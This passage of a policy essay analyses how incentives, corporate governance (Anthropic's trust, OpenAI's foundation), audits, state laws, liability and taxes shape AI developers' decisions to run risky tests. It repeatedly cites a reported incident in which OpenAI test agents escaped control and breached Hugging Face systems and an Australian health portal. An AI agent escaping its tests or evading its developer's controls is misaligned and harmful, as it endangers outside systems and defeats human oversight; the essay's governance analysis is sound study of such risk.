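However, most of the signers probably don't decide when a test should stop. A researcher can also sincerely want the whole industry to slow down but oppose a pause at her own company because she thinks a less careful competitor would take the lead. In that case w is high and the project still goes ahead. The letter is therefore good evidence of what insiders believe but weaker evidence of what their companies will do.

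### What experts and the public expect

AI experts are in some ways more relaxed about the danger of AI than the public, as we might expect if insiders underestimate it. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
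| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |

The experts may be more positive because they understand AI better, or because they will gain more from it. The last row shows that they expect to gain more. The laboratory experiments on the affect heuristic found that people who like a technology also tend to judge it safer, so the effects of knowledge and self-interest are hard to separate.

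In the same survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Both groups knew the field, so general expertise does not easily explain the gap. Company employees might know something reassuring about their employers, or people who distrust AI companies might prefer to work at a university.

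Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Researchers' disagreement with the public may therefore be partly about whether the benefits are worth the risk, and someone who expects to share in those benefits is not neutral on that question.

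The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 were more pessimistic. Assuming no new precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or deception, their average estimate was 21.5%.

These figures are hard to interpret because a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100bn of financial damage. At the $10m per life used earlier, $100bn is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths, so two experts who gave the same answer may have imagined very different disasters. Saeri and colleagues treat the numbers as summaries of belief, which may not match real frequencies. The results show that experts as a group do not dismiss the danger, but the study did not survey the public, so we can't tell from it whether experts worry less than outsiders would.

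Neither Pew's survey nor the one by Grace and colleagues separates the people who decide whether to run a test from other AI experts. A university researcher who publishes on AI counts as an expert in both surveys but has no part in OpenAI's decisions.

### Optimists and shareholders

AI companies may attract people who think the work is safe. Suppose the true chance of a serious accident is 10%. Half of the available engineers estimate it at 2% and the other half at 18%, so their average is right. If only the first half are willing to join, the company's staff will put the risk at a fifth of its true level, even if nobody is careless or dishonest. In *Rational Overoptimism* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen described how, when people disagree about the odds, those who choose an activity tend to be the ones who overestimate its chance of success.

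Worried staff may also leave, which would strengthen the effect by making the remaining staff more optimistic on average, even if nobody changes their mind. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

But some people join AI companies because they are afraid of AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. They might think AI in general is very dangerous and still be optimistic about their own company's part in it. Their view of their own company's risk matters to outsiders when one of its tests goes wrong. To measure selection properly, researchers would have to compare the risk estimates of people who accepted jobs at AI companies with those of equally qualified people who turned them down.

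Owning shares in the company can give insiders a financial reason either to run a risky test or to delay it. Suppose a researcher owns $10m of shares. Delaying a test would reduce the company's value by 2%, while going ahead carries a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the company's value. The delay would cost her $200,000, and the risk of an accident has an expected cost to her of $50,000, so she would be $150,000 better off on average if the test went ahead. If the chance of an accident were above 4%, she would be better off waiting.

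Suppose the accident would also do $1bn of harm that the company never pays for, and she counts harm to outsiders at 1% of its size. That gives her a $100,000 reason to delay, which isn't enough to change her decision. A colleague with the same concern for outsiders but only $1m of shares has a $15,000 reason to go ahead, and would delay. Larger holdings can therefore change a decision even when concern for outsiders stays the same.

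Some AI employees hold very large stakes and can sell part of them before any accident happens. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6bn of shares at a price that valued the company at $500bn. Like the executives of Bear Stearns, they keep that money whatever happens later. But many of them still hold shares that a disaster could make worthless.

Equity can also affect what insiders tell outsiders. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After news reports about such agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares. His refusal shows that money does not always decide whether insiders stay free to criticize a company, but most people would find it hard to give up that much. Outsiders learn about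 dangers inside a company largely from people like him.

### When companies withhold models

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that insiders who can already use a powerful model underestimate what everyone else loses when the company withholds it. This is the second error described in the first section.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions. During those nine months OpenAI's researchers could work with the full model, but most outside researchers could not. Withholding it may have been sensible at the time, but OpenAI lost less from the delay than the outside researchers did.

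In a more recent example, Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI to help analyze the attack on the company, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack code they needed to examine, according to ThreatCluster's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*. The OpenAI agents that carried out the attack had reduced safeguards, while the commercial models available to the investigators had full ones. Hugging Face had to rely on models it could run itself, which a smaller organization might not have managed.

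OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have made a broader case for access. They wrote that a safer future is one in which power is widely distributed, so that more people can help society prepare for AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They compared this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belts instead of stopping people from driving. The argument has some force for defenders such as Hugging Face's investigators, but it also supports selling OpenAI's product, and wider access would help attackers too.

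An AI company is less likely than the FDA to refuse too often, because it loses revenue when it withholds a model. Its customers' willingness to pay also gives it a rough measure of what they lose without the model. That measure understates the loss when people would use the model to protect others. A volunteer who maintains free software may have a much greater need than a rich customer for a model that can find security flaws, but be able to pay much less for it.

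Outsiders fare worst when a company withholds a model from the public and keeps using it internally. They can't benefit from using the model, but they still bear the risk of an accident in the company's tests.

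## AI developers: boards, audits, liability and who may stop a project

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The table compares the main designs that companies and governments have adopted or proposed. It uses the first section's symbols for the insider's benefit (b), return share (s), concern for outsiders (w) and perceived chance of harm (q).

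| Design | What it mainly changes | Can it stop a project? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust, which elects directors | Who decides, and perhaps w | Only by replacing directors | The seven founders, with a shareholder majority |
| OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Who decides, and perhaps w | Its safety committee can halt a release | The foundation, within limits agreed with two states |
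| Outside evaluators working inside a company | q | Only if the company lets them | The company |
| State transparency laws | q | No | The state, or Congress by overriding it |
| The EU's AI Act | s and q | The European Commission can restrict sales in the EU | EU lawmakers |
| The White House accord | q | No | Each company |
| Lawsuits | s, and b if the company must give up profits | Yes, if a judge orders it | Lawmakers, by granting immunity |
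| Compulsory insurance | s and q | Only if no insurer will cover the project | Lawmakers |
| Taxes on AI | b, and the money available for oversight | No | Lawmakers |

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This lets directors consider harm to outsiders but does little to make them do so. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that outsiders cannot sue directors who neglect them. Shareholders can, but courts rarely overrule the balance directors strike. The weight given to outsiders' interests therefore depends heavily on who the directors are.

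The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed the trust so that its five trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic. They control a single share that elects directors but pays nothing.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* adds that the trust elects three of them by itself, but the fourth also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent,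 but it exempts companies that have a controlling holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and it has no say over individual tests. To intervene, it would have to replace directors, who would then have to give management new instructions. That might change a policy, but probably not in time to stop an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which was over within three days.

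Under the 2023 terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as a failsafe for investors, while the online post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats it as a reason to doubt that the trust has any real power. NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholder votes.

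Any one founder can therefore save the trust. If all seven agree, the second condition may be easy to meet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders jointly direct 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If those votes count toward the majority, the founders would need no other votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

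It is also hard to hold the trustees to their task. They elect one another, and only the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can sue them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that stockholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something dangerous and profitable.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Since October 2025 the foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the corporation's directors may not consider shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained these terms before allowing the restructuring.

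On paper this is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, because a committee can reject a particular model and two state officials have an interest in the terms. But the committee's explicit power concerns releases, so it is less clear that it could have stopped the July tests. The same people also fill most seats on both boards. The foundation received about 26% of the corporation, worth around $130bn at the time. It will have more to give away if the company grows, which is a reason to favor growth that Anthropic's trustees don't have.

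### How money can pull a company back

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and run it in a dirtier, more profitable way. A small shareholder would gain $1,000 by accepting. She would give up $100,000 to prevent the pollution, but her shares have only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, so her concern counts for only ten cents in her decision. She and others like her sell. Directors who see this coming may make the company dirtier themselves to keep control.

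A takeover of this kind could not succeed at Anthropic, where public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people, and that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a large stake in a company that cannot do without them.

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which answered to no shareholders, used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. But employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had offered them all jobs, and Altman was back within days. Employees also had money at stake, because investors considered pulling out of a share sale when the board dismissed him. The sale closed the following February and valued OpenAI at $80bn, up from $29bn a year earlier.

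The sums at Anthropic are larger. NPR puts the employees' combined holdings at $232bn. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists suppliers such as Nvidia and Broadcom among the buyers of $26bn of shares sold alongside the public offering. Anthropic has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8bn due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96bn, or about $68bn a year. A long pause that cut into sales would therefore hurt the company financially even if every shareholder favored it.

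Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the listing that the money strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing. He has a point, because Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised another $107.3bn. Together, these would cover the first year's commitments more than three times.

Employees can also use their leverage for ends other than profit, as the founding of Anthropic and the 2026 letter from AI workers suggest. OpenAI's staff may have supported Altman because they trusted him, or because the board barely explained its decision to fire him. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls its own account of their motives speculation.

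OpenAI's later history also suggests that outsiders can slow the drift. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general, who had legal power over the nonprofit and owned no shares in the company.

The Harvard chapter suggests tying employees' pay to safety, for example by giving them fewer shares at the end of three years if the company has caused accidents in that time. This would raise each employee's return share, but it would also give everyone a reason to keep quiet about accidents, so the chapter proposes an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. It concedes that some harms take longer than three years to appear and that recruits would dislike waiting longer for their shares.

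### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace.

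Suppose Anthropic's next project carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and a less careful rival's carries 3%. If the rival will go ahead regardless, a pause at Anthropic removes the 1% risk and adds none. The pause increases the total risk only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of leading the rival to start a project it would not have started otherwise, because a third of 3% is 1%.

Staying near the front of AI development may help in other ways, for example if rivals copy Anthropic's safety methods. But these arguments all depend on guesses about what competitors will do, and a company that earns money by continuing is not a neutral judge of those guesses.

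When the company listed in November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. That sounds much like the old commitment, but he made it in a speech, and management can change its mind. Such promises may still have legal force. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit claims OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. If that claim succeeds, companies will have a reason to keep their safety promises, but also another reason to word them vaguely.

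### Who chooses the auditor?

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators who would work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator can correct q, the decision-maker's estimate of the danger, before anything goes wrong. A believable second estimate would have stopped the insider in the first section, who approved a project only because he underestimated the danger.

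A company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave or can limit what they see, as OpenAI limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators would be harder to ignore if they could report a danger to a regulator without the company's permission. They could stop a test only if the company had agreed in advance that their objection would be binding.

Two other arrangements rely on auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large developers from 2028. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to "self-police".

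If a developer hires and pays its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less.

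A government could fund AI audits in the same way, but the risk from AI is harder to measure. Gujarat's auditors measured dust coming out of a chimney, and someone could check the reading the next day. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring the chance that an agent will escape. An auditor can check whether a company followed its written safety plan, but the plan itself may be poor.

### What state laws make companies reveal

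In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would disclose more, the law would protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and governments would collect reports of harm.

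California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on developers' own disclosures than on outside checks. Large developers must publish their safety plans and follow them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send it summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This last requirement is unusual because it covers models that customers never see. Developers can be fined up to $1m per violation. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

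The definition of a critical incident also leaves a large gap. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures no one, like the one at Hugging Face, may therefore not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. Neither state can use its transparency law to block a model, but published plans and incident reports give attorneys general more evidence to use in court.

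California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI under older laws. CBS News reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. The state seeks $2,500 per violation, as well as better monitoring and secure testing (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The penalty would be much larger if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who relied on a misleading promise.

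The state's other demands matter more. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, which would limit what the company may test. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state considers risky. Taking those profits would reduce b instead of raising s, and the state would not have to estimate how much harm a worse accident might have done.

### An accident nobody could pay for

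A company worth far more than TEPCO can still be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough. At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1tn. An imaginary developer of the same value might run a testing program with a 0.1% chance of killing a million people. At $10m per life, as before, those deaths would be a harm of $10tn, and the expected harm would be $10bn. A more secure test facility would cost $2bn and halve the risk.

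| | Expected loss without the facility | Expected loss with it | Saving | Worth $2bn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $10bn | $5bn | $5bn | Yes |
| The owners | $1.1bn | $0.55bn | $0.55bn | No |

The owners' return share is at most 11%, because they can lose only what the company is worth. The victims would receive even less, because much of a technology company's value lies in expected future profits, which would disappear after such an accident. A developer with $131.8bn in cash, the amount Anthropic reported in September, could pay about 1.3% of the claims. After a smaller accident, suppliers with long contracts might compete with the victims for that money.

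A regulator can fine a company for carelessness before anyone is hurt. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. On Anthropic's recent revenue, the maximum would be about $2bn. In the example, the owners would build the facility to avoid such a fine only if they thought the chance of being fined without it was at least 70% or so.

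The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, which could cost far more than a fine. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market. It largely leaves out those they use only for internal processes, so it would do little to stop a test of an unreleased prototype.

**Strict liability.** In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating the Risk of Catastrophic Harm from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. Victims would not have to show what precaution the company missed, which is difficult when only the company understands its systems. The EU's new product liability rules impose a more limited form of strict liability on software sold after December 9, 2026, under which victims must still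 show that the product was defective.

Neither version makes a company pay money it does not have. Weil's most unusual proposal deals with that.

**Punitive damages for near misses.** When a limited accident shows that a company was running a much larger risk, Weil would let the victims collect extra damages for the harm that could have happened. In the example, $8.9tn of the $10tn is more than the company could ever pay. A 0.1% chance of that is an expected loss of $8.9bn. Suppose the testing program also has a 5% chance of causing a minor break-in that does $10m of damage. To make the company bear the missing $8.9bn, the court would have to award:

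**$8.9bn ÷ 0.05 = $178bn**

The owners would then face the full expected harm of $10bn. If the secure facility also halved the chance of a break-in, it would save them $5bn and they would build it. If it prevented only the catastrophe, the court would have to reduce the damages against companies that had built one.

The proposal is clever because a company can pay for a near miss while the company still exists. But $178bn is 17,800 times the actual damage, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Weil accepts that the law would have to change. A court would also need an estimate of the 0.1% figure, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred.

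The most serious problem with very large damages seems to be that they encourage companies to conceal harm, as larger fines for pollution do. OpenAI and Anthropic would have been much slower to disclose their break-ins if the first victim to sue could have collected $178bn. Such damages would probably work only with outside monitoring, strong protection for whistleblowers and a large reduction for companies that report promptly.

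**Compulsory insurance.** Weil would also require developers to carry insurance in proportion to the harm they could cause. As with reactors, this would encourage care only if insurers could inspect the tests. Nobody could insure the full $10tn, because the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, was below $1tn in 2025. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

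A smaller requirement, such as $20bn, would still pay for inspections and compensate the victims of moderate accidents. AI companies could also share larger losses, as American reactor owners do, which would give them a reason to check on each other. But there are only a handful of leading developers, and they would be inspecting their closest competitors' secrets.

### Taxes on AI

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share gains with those who bear the costs, and to pay for oversight. American politicians have begun to propose such taxes. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in shares, and Virginia's legislature approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use.

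Taxes suit measurable harms, such as the strain on a local power grid, but are a poor way to prevent a break-in. A careful test incurs the same electricity tax as a careless one, and could incur slightly more, because a second AI system that monitors the agents also uses power. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that measurement is hard and that companies might move their computing to places with lower taxes.

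Their third reason is more promising for accident risk. Many proposed rules need inspectors whom governments cannot afford, and a levy on AI companies could provide steady funding for these inspectors. It could also pay for audits, as the central fund did in Gujarat, so that developers no longer choose who inspects them. In the United States, Congress can pass major tax laws by a simple majority in the Senate, while other laws often need sixty votes.

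### What say do outsiders have?

Most of these designs let officials or experts act for outsiders, who have had little direct say themselves. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and described in the final version how they had responded. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot and trained a model on the result. Both exercises seem to have been sincere, but neither let the public decide whether a company could run a dangerous test.

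The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organized by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Under the Participation Principle that Jonker proposed, people may take part in decisions that put them at risk. The ban would apply something similar to the whole field.

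It is hard to decide which public must agree, and how. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests reached a health portal in Australia, and an American vote would not represent the portal's users. Requiring a majority in a referendum might block many useful projects along with the dangerous ones. Pew's survey found widespread public concern about AI, but respondents answered general questions without hearing evidence.

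A panel of ordinary people, like the one that considered DNA research in Cambridge, would be more practical. Its members could hear from developers, security specialists and people who hope to benefit, then set conditions for a whole class of tests. The Cambridge panel had a link to the city council, and an AI panel would need a similar link to somebody with the power to stop a company.

### Three objections to stricter rules

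**Rules can protect large companies by keeping small competitors out.** A $5m annual audit would cost a company with $500m in revenue 1% of that revenue, but it would cost Anthropic less than 0.01% at its current annualized revenue. Less competition would leave the largest companies with even more power over everyone else. SB 53 reduces this problem by placing its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. But a small company can also train or acquire a dangerous model, so an exemption based on revenue alone would be a mistake. Funding audits through a levy on revenue would be fairer than charging every company the same fee.

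**Rules sometimes delay useful products**, which harms people who need them, as it did AIDS patients and Hugging Face's investigators. This objection is much weaker against rules for internal tests, because nobody outside OpenAI was waiting for ExploitGym results, and monitoring the agents need not delay anything. For releases, it could help to publish estimates of the harm from allowing a dangerous product and from delaying a useful one, as it could for drugs.

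If a state or country regulates AI developers on its own, the work may move to someone less careful, especially tests that a company can run from anywhere. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that competition from permissive Chinese models might lead American companies to rethink their safeguards.

How much work would move depends on the rule. Europe can apply its AI Act to any company that sells there, wherever it does its research, and few companies would give up that market to avoid publishing a safety plan. Large-scale training also needs data centers that take years to build, which is why Anthropic has signed long contracts. A ban on an entire kind of research would give companies far more reason to leave than a requirement to isolate and monitor it. A company that moved could still harm people in the country it left, and would have less influence over how that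 country's government responded.
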